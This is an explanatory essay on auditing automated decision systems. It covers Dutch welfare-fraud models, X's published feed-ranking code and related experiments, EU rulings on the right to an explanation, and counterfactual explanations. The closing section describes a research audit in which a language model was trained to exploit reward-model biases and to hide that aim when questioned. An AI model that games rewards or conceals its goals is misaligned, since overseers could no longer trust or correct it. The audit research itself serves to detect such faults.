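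The city couldn't answer the council's argument about proportion with bias tests. That argument doesn't depend on emotion, although De Koning thought the council was too emotional about the benefits system ever to support the project. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, knew that the caseworkers discriminated too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the burden of reporting every small change in a recipient's life.

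De Zwart objected to using records of people's past behaviour to judge what they would do next. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. Better procedures may not win the trust of the people being scored, either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which cites Smart Check, describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

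### Relying on the city's numbers

The reporters acknowledge that Amsterdam could have given them wrong or invented figures. They saw no sign of this, and their results mostly agreed with internal reports that the city hadn't written for the public. The figures also embarrassed the city, so it is unlikely to have invented them.

They were more worried about mistakes. The city couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same. The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues propose could have confirmed that the city used the same files each time, but not that staff had recorded the cases correctly.

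This arrangement still produced a count of mistakes for each group, which Rotterdam's leaked records couldn't provide, and no applicant's file left the city. The work took eight months and depended on officials who wanted to cooperate. The arrangement would be harder to trust with an agency that was defending its model in court, as the French agency is.

### Who acted on the findings

Officials in both cities had stopped using the models before the reporters published. Rotterdam suspended its system in 2021, after the city's independent auditor, the Rotterdam Court of Audit, reported that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment* incorrectly credits the reporters' 2023 investigation with forcing the suspension.

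Rotterdam had known about some of the problems for longer. Its code included a test for whether certain groups were over-represented among high-risk people. The city never ran that code, but it ran similar tests, which showed over-representation, and it kept using the model with fewer proxies. In 2021 the alderman Richard Moti still said there was "no bias in both the input and output". His own staff already had evidence that he was wrong, but outsiders needed the model to prove it.

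After seeing the reporters' results, the city accepted that the model was biased and said it had reached similar conclusions itself. It also decided that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. In 2023 it was choosing people for investigation at random while it worked on a replacement.

The reporters don't describe anyone in either city who used the model to overturn a decision. A flag only started an investigation, so a person had nothing to appeal until an official cut their benefits, and by then the dispute was about a loan or a bank statement. Someone who objected to being selected would have needed a court willing to rule on the model's use of their sex or language.

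### Dutch rules since 2025

In October 2025 Rotterdam's administration submitted new rules for algorithms to the city council. *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025) describes a process in which staff must consider not using an algorithm at all, list the ones they do use in a register, and assess how high-risk ones affect people's rights. The city also planned guidance for its lawyers on which documents about algorithms to publish routinely, which could have helped the reporters who spent a year arguing for the model file.

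Registers are useful only if officials fill them in. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an October article on the local-government news site Gemeente.nu, reported that officials often didn't know about the national framework for algorithms or found it too complex, and that entries in the national register were incomplete. Its headline called algorithms that councils buy from companies a blind spot. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them, according to Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026).

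Other recent advice is closer to what Amsterdam learned. Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026) reported in September that the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, the government's economic forecaster, had warned that good predictions don't automatically lead to better results for society. The bureau wants agencies to evaluate the whole process, including what officials do with the predictions. The same month, the Dutch privacy regulator said that the tax authority may use sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*). Obermeyer's team needed such data, a record of each patient's race, to find the bias in Optum's software.

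In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration (*Global*, 2026). Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reported that it also told public bodies to stop using such systems before a ban took effect, and added that there was strikingly little evidence that they worked. Rotterdam's 50 per cent improvement over chance and Amsterdam's failed pilot are consistent with that claim, but two cities are too few to establish it for every agency.

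An algorithm meant to help people can raise some of the same worries. Since 2022 the national benefits agency has used one to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them found through the algorithm. But in May 2025 the national Court of Audit reported serious flaws and warned that the agency could use what parents said for other purposes. Colleagues who look for fraud could also read the advisers' notes. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the agency was still using the algorithm and still hadn't entered it in the register, so parents couldn't look up how it worked.

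## X: a recommendation system with published code

X, the social network known as Twitter until July 2023, publishes much of the code that chooses which posts its users see. It does this without a court order, and now updates the published code every few weeks. Outsiders have far more to read than the Houston teachers did, but they can't tell from the code why a particular post reached a particular person, because that depends on a trained model and on that person's past activity on X.

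### How X assembles a feed

When someone opens the "For You" feed, X's software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A trained model then estimates how likely this person is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a number, adds up the results and puts the highest totals first:

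score = (chance of a like × weight for likes) + (chance of a reply × weight for replies) + …

Filters remove posts such as duplicates, spam and those from blocked accounts, some before scoring and some after. A blogger who read the August 2026 code with the help of AI found that the software gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35 (JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*). The other 15 are spares in case the last filters remove some posts.

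X's staff choose the reaction weights in this formula, so the weights are some evidence of what the company wants from its users. The model that supplies the probabilities has its own weights, which it learned from records of how people reacted to earlier posts.

### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter released the code of its recommendation system on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to Social Media Today, the company said it was aiming for "the highest possible degree of transparency" while leaving out anything that might endanger users' safety and privacy or help bad actors.

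In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan explained that Twitter's release left out a lot. Twitter withheld the trained models and the data, which would have exposed its users' activity. For most of the models that detect rule-breaking posts, it also withheld the training code. Narayanan thought this a significant omission because platforms increasingly push borderline posts down the feed without telling the author, instead of deleting them as they once would have.

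The reaction weights weren't in the main code either. *Engagement Weight Calculator* points out that the code has a setting for each weight, with a placeholder value of 0.0 and a permitted range from −10,000 to 10,000. Twitter published the real values separately, and Narayanan considered them the most important part of the release. No major platform had published its formula for weighting reactions before.

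### Scoring two posts

Suppose Priya follows two people. One has posted a photograph of a heron, and the other a complaint about cyclists. The table combines invented probabilities for Priya's reactions with the 2023 weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* list most of these weights. The table leaves out a few reactions, such as clicking on the author's profile.

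| Reaction | Weight | Heron | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 5% |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0.02% |

The heron scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.135 + 0.15 − 0.074 = 0.33. The complaint scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.675 + 0.75 − 0.37 − 0.074 = 1.01. Priya sees the complaint first, although she is five times as likely to like the heron.

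But suppose the model has learned from her history that she likes cycling, and predicts a 1.5 per cent chance of negative feedback on the complaint. The complaint's score drops to 0.27 and the heron post ranks first. A change of one percentage point in one prediction has reversed the order, with the code and the reaction weights unchanged. In 2023, outsiders did not have the prediction or the model that would have made it.

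Outsiders couldn't be sure of even the weights for long. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives a reply the value of 27 reposts, twice the figure in the table. Twitter changed the file soon after the release, which probably explains the difference.

The code did show that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between 2 and 4. If the heron's photographer had subscribed and received the full multiplier, the photograph would have scored 1.32, higher than the model's initial score for the complaint. Narayanan warned against concluding that subscribers got two to four times as many views. A score's effect on reach depends on what else is in each feed and how people respond, and only Twitter could measure it, by running tests on its users.

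### The Grok-based model

Musk had promised to keep the 2023 code up to date. In *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026), Hutchinson complains that Twitter never did, though *Reference & Glossary* lists a second release in September 2025. By then X was about to replace the system. According to Social Media Today, Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" since November. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X published code for the new version on 20 January 2026 and that Musk promised monthly updates.

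The new ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. In the old system, engineers had built separate components to estimate things they thought mattered, such as how likely one user was to interact with another, which Twitter singled out in 2023. The new model instead learns what matters from a person's history of likes, replies and shares. X (2026) wrote in its notes for developers that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

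Like the new formula, the 2023 one multiplied predicted probabilities. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral student at the University of Graz, therefore misdescribed the change in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) when he said that the previous version had counted real likes and shares, whereas the new one used Grok's guesses. The change removed the engineers' own list of relevant facts, which outsiders could at least read and argue with. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that such decisions were becoming hidden from X's own engineers as well, which is Burrell's third kind of opacity.

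A deliberate preference also becomes harder to spot. In 2023 the boost for subscribers was a multiplier that anyone could find in the code. A model trained on people's reactions might learn to favour the same accounts because they tend to get replies, and that preference would not appear in the code.

X also withheld the reaction weights from the January release "for security reasons", though it had disclosed them in 2023. Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said nobody could use it for an audit. Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks for his research, couldn't reproduce the feed without the trained model. In May X added a small two-layer trained model that people could run on their own computers. Programmers can use it to see how the parts work together, but the live model may well rank the same posts differently.

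### The August 2026 release

On 13 August X published far more, including the reaction weights, the filters and the code that trains the live model. The published code grew to 10 or 15 times its previous size, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), lists the weights. A like still counted 0.5 and a repost 1. A reply counted 5, copying a post's link 20, "not interested" −43.2 and a report −234.

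Under these weights, the heron photograph scores 0.13 and the complaint 0.02. This calculation treats all negative feedback as "not interested" and leaves out replies that the author responds to, which aren't in the list of predictions X published in May. The result isn't enough to conclude that X wanted to promote arguments less, because a new model may give different probabilities for the same posts, and staff may have adjusted the weights to suit it.

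Many users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes. The next day, X added an explanation that each weight is multiplied by the chance that a particular viewer will take that action, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If Priya has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

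The August code also contains more readable rules than X suggested when it talked about removing heuristics. After the model runs, the software multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It cuts an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5 per cent of its score and the third to about 44 per cent. It can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. If two people follow each other, a likely reply from one is weighted 20 instead of 5 when the other's original posts are scored.

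A separate set of rules decides whether X may show a post at all. These rules are stricter for posts by authors the user doesn't follow, and JOPR counted 26 checks that apply only to those posts. A post that a spam detector has wrongly labelled may therefore reach only the author's followers. One filter removes certain posts from recommendations because of Brazilian election law, and the programmers quoted the statute above it in the code. A lawyer could compare the filter with the statute. Civio wants to check rules of this kind in BOSCO.

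Authors still need to know which labels they have. X began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can download a summary of the labels it applied to their account and posts over the past month. This is more than Rotterdam told the people it scored. But the file contains totals rather than the labels on each post, so an author with 40 posts and three spam labels may have trouble identifying the three posts and disputing their labels.

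### Whether the published code is the code that runs

X could publish one program and run another, a risk Kroll and colleagues warned about for published code in general. Musk acknowledged the problem in July 2026, when he promised to release X's entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matched it. Ten days later, X had not named the reviewers or explained how they would work, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026).

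The reviewers would have to check more than the code. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found new labels in December for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. But Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the last switch controlling this isn't in the public code. He thinks it's probably on, and he may be right, but two systems with identical code would rank posts differently if the switch were on in only one of them.

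Mick also tracked the weight for "not interested", which went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, while the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to about 0.71. An outsider trying to explain a feed from October would need that month's settings.

People without any access could run a crude test of whether X uses the code it published. Under the published rules, some posts should never appear in a feed, such as those containing a word the user has muted. Volunteers could record their feeds and look for exceptions. Enough exceptions would prove that X was running something else, but finding none wouldn't prove a match, since many different programs could follow the same rules. To confirm a match, someone would need to run the published code with the live model, settings and inputs for a sample of real feeds, and check that it produced the same order. X could let auditors do this on its own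 computers, much as Amsterdam ran the reporters' tests. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment to each version of the model and settings, so that auditors who arrive months later could check that the version they receive hasn't been altered.

### What experiments on feeds found

The 2023 code weights replies so heavily that a reader might guess the system will promote anger. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) quotes a similar argument about the new model, that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions, so a model trained on reactions will favour them without any instruction from Musk. This is plausible, but the code can't confirm it because the posts and the people aren't in the code.

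Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the idea on real feeds in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter released its code. They recruited about 800 American users and collected the posts at the top of each person's algorithmic feed, along with the latest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants could rate both sets without knowing anything about the formula. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports the differences between the two sets in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary.

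Posts in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger than posts in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 68 per cent of the algorithm's posts would be angrier than the average chronological post. The algorithm's posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left people feeling worse about that side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

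The participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, by 0.06, but they valued its choices of political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's formula was therefore promoting political posts that its users didn't especially want, which nobody could have calculated from the published weights. The study measured people's immediate reactions and didn't test whether the feed changed their opinions over time.

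Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign for an experiment published in Science in November 2025. The volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or contempt for democracy. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Seeing fewer of them made people feel about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The researchers didn't need X's permission or its code. They measured how moving such posts affects people, but not how often X's own ranking moves them.

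Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of X's ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, which Nature published in February 2026. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions, for example on the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way didn't move back. The researchers found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after the switch, and this is the likely reason their views didn't move back.

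Random assignment matters here because feeds and news events can change at the same time. An Australian study found that views of Musk's posts jumped after he endorsed Trump in July 2024, and some people took this as evidence that X had boosted him. A Slashdot commenter objected that the endorsement was huge news everywhere and would have drawn attention without any boost. Comparing views before and after can't separate these two explanations. Gauthier's experiment could separate the feed's effect from the effect of the news because both groups were living through the same events.

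None of this proves that Musk or his engineers intended a conservative slant. The experiment took place before X adopted the Grok-based model, so the size of the effect may have changed. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment to find out, because reading the new code wouldn't be enough.

### Europe's route to the data

Experiments like these rely on volunteers, who may not resemble other users. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers ask for the company's own records. Under Article 40, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give qualifying researchers, including some at nonprofits, access to public data such as posts and view counts to study risks to society. Since October 2025, academics have also been able to apply for data that isn't public, such as records of what a platform recommended. A national regulator vets the project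 and then tells the company to provide the data, though the company can object that this would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

X had, however, been restricting researchers' access to its data. Narayanan noted in 2023 that Musk had fired Twitter's algorithmic transparency team and all but ended research through its data service. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for keeping researchers from public data. It found that X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting this data automatically, and that its application process needlessly obstructed them. The fine also covered X's paid blue check marks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and its archive of advertisements. Musk denounced the decision, and X challenged it in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

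The company was publishing its code while fighting a fine for withholding public posts from researchers. The posts would be more useful than the code for learning how the feed affects people. Narayanan similarly argues that data matters more than the algorithm in building these systems, since two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

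The Commission has been investigating the feed separately. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system and ordered it to preserve records of future changes. A year later, just after X published the first Grok-based code, the Commission extended the investigation to cover the new model. Its powers also cover the results of tests in which X shows different versions of the feed to different groups of users and compares their behavior. X hasn't published these results on GitHub, but they would show how changing the weights affects the spread of angry posts, if X has measured this.

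## A refused phone contract in Austria: an explanation in place of the formula

People whom a company has turned down usually want to know about that one decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives them some rights to find out. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled, in the case of a customer in Austria who had been refused a phone contract, that these rights include an explanation the person can understand. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula.

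### A contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had carried out the assessment.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The agency had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK couldn't understand her score from what she had received, and that the agency had broken the law.

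The decision became final, but the agency still gave CK nothing more. She asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, to make the agency comply. The city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough, so she took the city to court.

The Vienna judges had to decide exactly what information the agency had to give CK, and appointed an expert to advise them. The expert thought she needed at least the data the agency had used about her, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Houston teachers similarly couldn't check their own scores without other teachers' data.

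The judges had good reason to want a check. According to the information the agency had given CK, her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had turned her down because the agency rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. In February 2022 the judges asked the CJEU what the GDPR entitled her to. The CJEU answered more than five years after CK had won her case against the agency.

### When a score counts as a decision

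Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let her give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Under Article 15 she can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing for her.

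Credit agencies argued that none of this applied to them because they only calculated scores and left the decisions to their clients. The German agency SCHUFA made this argument against a woman known as OQ, who had been unable to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to say which facts it had counted or how it had weighted them, on the grounds that these were trade secrets.

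The CJEU (2023) rejected the argument. The German judges handling OQ's case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency could reply that it hadn't decided anything, and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

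A bank can still argue that its staff don't draw strongly on the score. Optum similarly insisted that doctors, not its software, chose patients for extra care. The best evidence would be a count of how often staff overrule a low score, but a refused borrower doesn't have the bank's records.

The ruling also cast doubt on the legality of German credit scoring, because an automated decision is illegal unless one of the exceptions covers it. Germany's scoring statute requires a scientifically recognised method and bars scores calculated only from addresses. The German judges doubted that the statute met the GDPR's conditions for an exception, and the CJEU left the question to them.

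### What the agency has to explain

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The regulation uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble, which isn't binding in the way the articles are. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote that no legally binding right existed.

In CK's case the CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. The judges reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the information they receive has to be good enough to let them contest it. The agency must concisely explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how.

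An agency can't meet this requirement by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also can't refuse by claiming that its calculations are too complicated to explain. Later in 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the release of BOSCO's source code, but the recipient was a foundation that wanted to check a whole program and could find people to read the code.

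The ruling is sensible for a customer who would otherwise receive pages of algebra. But the Vienna expert had wanted CK to have the formula so that she could check the agency's own account, and a plain explanation doesn't let her do that. The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list, but it pointed out that CK already had a separate right to see her data and correct mistakes. It also said she could demand the credit profile the operator had received, if the agency had withheld it. If that profile differed from the result the agency had given her, the agency would have to explain the difference.

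This should help CK, who knows that the two results conflict. Someone who receives a false explanation that fits the refusal has no such clue. The word "actually" obliges the company to tell the truth, but that person has to trust that it did.

### Trade secrets go to a judge

The CJEU ruled that if a company believes a full explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that Austria couldn't decide the outcome in advance, because the GDPR requires the authority or court to weigh the interests in each case.

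Under the European procedure, a company that wants to keep information secret has to show it to the judges. Such a rule could have helped the Wisconsin justices in Loomis's case, because they never found out how COMPAS treated gender.

A judge may need help to understand a scoring formula, as the Vienna judges did, but an expert who has the formula and CK's data can recalculate her score and compare it with the agency's explanation. The Vienna judges had asked whether an authority or court could make this check without showing CK the protected information. The CJEU told them to weigh the interests at stake but didn't spell out a duty to check the explanation. If a court does obtain the formula, it would be a waste not to make the check.

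The CJEU interprets EU law but doesn't decide the dispute itself, so the case went back to the court in Vienna. The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Explaining what would have changed the result

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed such "counterfactual explanations" for this kind of case. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she earned £45,000.

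In general, the company names one or more facts about the person and gives other values that would have changed the score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the changes are as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues call the result the "closest possible world" in which the person gets the loan, a term they borrowed from a philosopher.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" proposes that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. A counterfactual can partly serve each purpose without revealing code or weights, so companies have less reason to object. The paper also proposes that companies give counterfactuals for every automated decision, including favourable ones and those in which a person had some part, which goes further than the GDPR.

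Suppose the lender from earlier adds a third fact to its formula and takes a point off for anyone who lives in a district called Northgate:

score = 0.5 × income band − 2 × missed payments − 1 (if in Northgate)

It still accepts anyone who scores at least 1. Leila lives in Northgate, is in income band 7 and has one missed payment on her record. She scores 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5, so the lender refuses her. Any one of these changes would have got her the loan:

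| Change | New score | What Leila could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Income band 8 instead of 7 | 1 | Earn more and apply again |
| No missed payment | 2.5 | Check whether the record is right |
| An address outside Northgate | 1.5 | Complain about the use of her address |

Suppose the missed payment on Leila's record is a mistake. If the lender gives her the second explanation, she knows that correcting the record would reverse the decision. Glenn Rodríguez could never prove that about the mistake in his COMPAS file. If the lender gives her only the first explanation, she may spend a year trying to get a pay rise. She could still find the mistake by asking for her data, but she wouldn't know that she would have got the loan without it.

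### Who picks the explanation

Wachter and colleagues admitted that many counterfactuals can fit one decision. They thought companies should often give several, chosen partly by what the person can realistically change. Companies can't simply pick the smallest change, because there is no obvious way to compare a difference of one income band with one missed payment or one change of address. Wachter and colleagues left open how to measure the size of a change.

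The lender can therefore choose which fact to cite, and it has good reason to cite Leila's income. That explanation is true and sounds fair, and it gives her no grounds for complaint. Germany's scoring statute would help her a little, because it requires companies to tell people beforehand if they will use their address in a score. But she would need a similar rule for every other fact a lender might prefer not to mention.

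Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this conflict of interest prevents such explanations from achieving their purpose. A company that is debugging its own model, or working with doctors on software to detect skin cancer, wants explanations to be as informative as possible, but a lender that has refused someone a loan wants an explanation the applicant can't use against it.

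To show how much freedom the lender has in choosing an explanation, the researchers took one person from a standard set of census data and a model built from many decision trees, like Rotterdam's. They used four common methods to measure how much each of 12 facts about the person contributed to the model's prediction. The methods gave clearly different answers. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the first fact on the list, while DiCE ranked the ninth highest. A company could run all four methods and send the customer whichever answer suited the company.

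The methods disagree because they measure different things. LIME measures how the result would respond to small changes in the person's data. SHAP compares the person with a reference group, which the company can choose. Suppose the average applicant is in income band 5 and the average accepted customer is in band 9. Compared with the average applicant, Leila's income put her 0.5 × (7 − 5) = 1 point ahead. Compared with the average accepted customer, it put her 0.5 × (7 − 9) = −1, or one point behind. The lender could correctly tell her either that her income had helped or that it had hurt.

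Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. But Leila's lender uses a simple formula, and seeing it settles the disagreement about her income. The CJEU was right that a complex formula doesn't explain much to a customer, but a formula with three facts may be the only explanation a lender can't slant. The judgment rules out only complex formulas, so a lender with a simple one could arguably comply by sending it with a few lines of plain language.

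Even when the company is honest, its explanation can mention only the facts the model was given. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, software that has a patient's age but not her smoking habits might attribute a disease to her age when smoking was the cause.

The experiment shows that companies could mislead people, but not that they do. CK's case is more direct evidence of the danger, because the Vienna judges thought there were clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, although it may have described a different score from the one the operator used.

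### Checking an explanation

A regulator with query access can fairly easily expose a false counterfactual by entering Leila's details with a higher income and seeing whether the lender's program accepts her. But this test would not reveal that a true explanation had left out Northgate.

Bordt and colleagues therefore think an examiner who can run the model should usually test its decisions directly, as the reporters in Rotterdam did, instead of studying the explanations. This is a better way to find discrimination, but Leila wouldn't learn from it whether her missed payment mattered.

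Choosing the changes herself would help Leila more, as Pepita Ceelie could when the reporters let her use a working copy of Rotterdam's model. Leila could remove the missed payment, then change her address, and see the effect of each. Lenders would object that customers could work out the formula this way, and they would be right about a formula this simple. A regulator could instead run a few changes for her, which would keep the formula secret without letting the lender choose the changes.

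Bordt and colleagues reach a position close to Rudin's on COMPAS. They argue that anyone who uses a black box will have some discretion over how to explain it, whatever the regulations require. A society that finds this unacceptable for some decisions has to forbid black boxes for those decisions and require models that people can read.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right that CK used covers only automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of a high-risk AI system. The person affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Many systems used in employment, education and access to essential services count as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring.

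According to an online guide, agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The company that built the system must give the deployer the information it needs through the instructions for use. In a case like CK's, the customer would therefore ask the phone operator. The operator could explain how it used the score, but would depend on the agency to explain how the score was produced.

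It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, which was also the original date for this article. In July, however, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027.

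The postponement didn't mention Article 86. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates, so the right to an explanation should formally apply already. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. A lender could reasonably argue that its system won't legally count as high-risk until December 2027, so it owes no explanation before then. A refused applicant could also reasonably answer that the EU would have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted this result.

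Even if the applicant won, the lender might not have much to tell her. The EU has postponed the duty on builders to supply instructions for use, among other rules. Until that duty applies, a lender that bought its software could owe an explanation without a right under the Act to the information it needs. The CJEU was worried about the same gap when it ruled that SCHUFA's scores counted as decisions.

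Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, if a high-risk system is already in use before the new date, the Act will generally apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Builders and users of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes. A private lender that keeps its old scoring software could therefore avoid Article 86 indefinitely, though its customers would still have their rights under the GDPR.

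## Language models: audits with weights and training data

Leila could have checked her lender's formula on paper, but a lender that used a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, would have no such formula to show her. One version of Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights. Anyone can get complete internal access by downloading them, but nobody can tell by reading them how the model will answer a question.

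A language model takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) is. It adds a likely one to the text and repeats the calculation. To train it, the developer starts with random weights and has the program predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, adjusting the weights slightly after each mistake. A second round of training adjusts the weights so that the model produces more of the answers that people or other programs rate highly. Programmers write the code that makes these adjustments, but nobody writes a rule for when the model should agree with a customer.

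The developer therefore doesn't understand the model much better than a stranger who has downloaded its weights. This is Burrell's third kind of opacity, which X's engineers also face with their Grok-based feed.

Auditors of language models also lack the standards of comparison that worked in other cases. Civio can compare BOSCO with the regulations, and ProPublica could compare COMPAS scores with arrests. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, usually with no record of whether it answered well, and an auditor may not know what kind of fault to look for. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it.

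### The hidden-objectives audit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They chose a fault that could arise in ordinary training. In the second round of training, a program called a reward model often scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit those mistakes to get high scores in ways that help nobody.

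The researchers generated a large set of fake documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on these documents, then trained it to exploit all but five of the biases. The finished model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited the other five biases, so it had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, rather than just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

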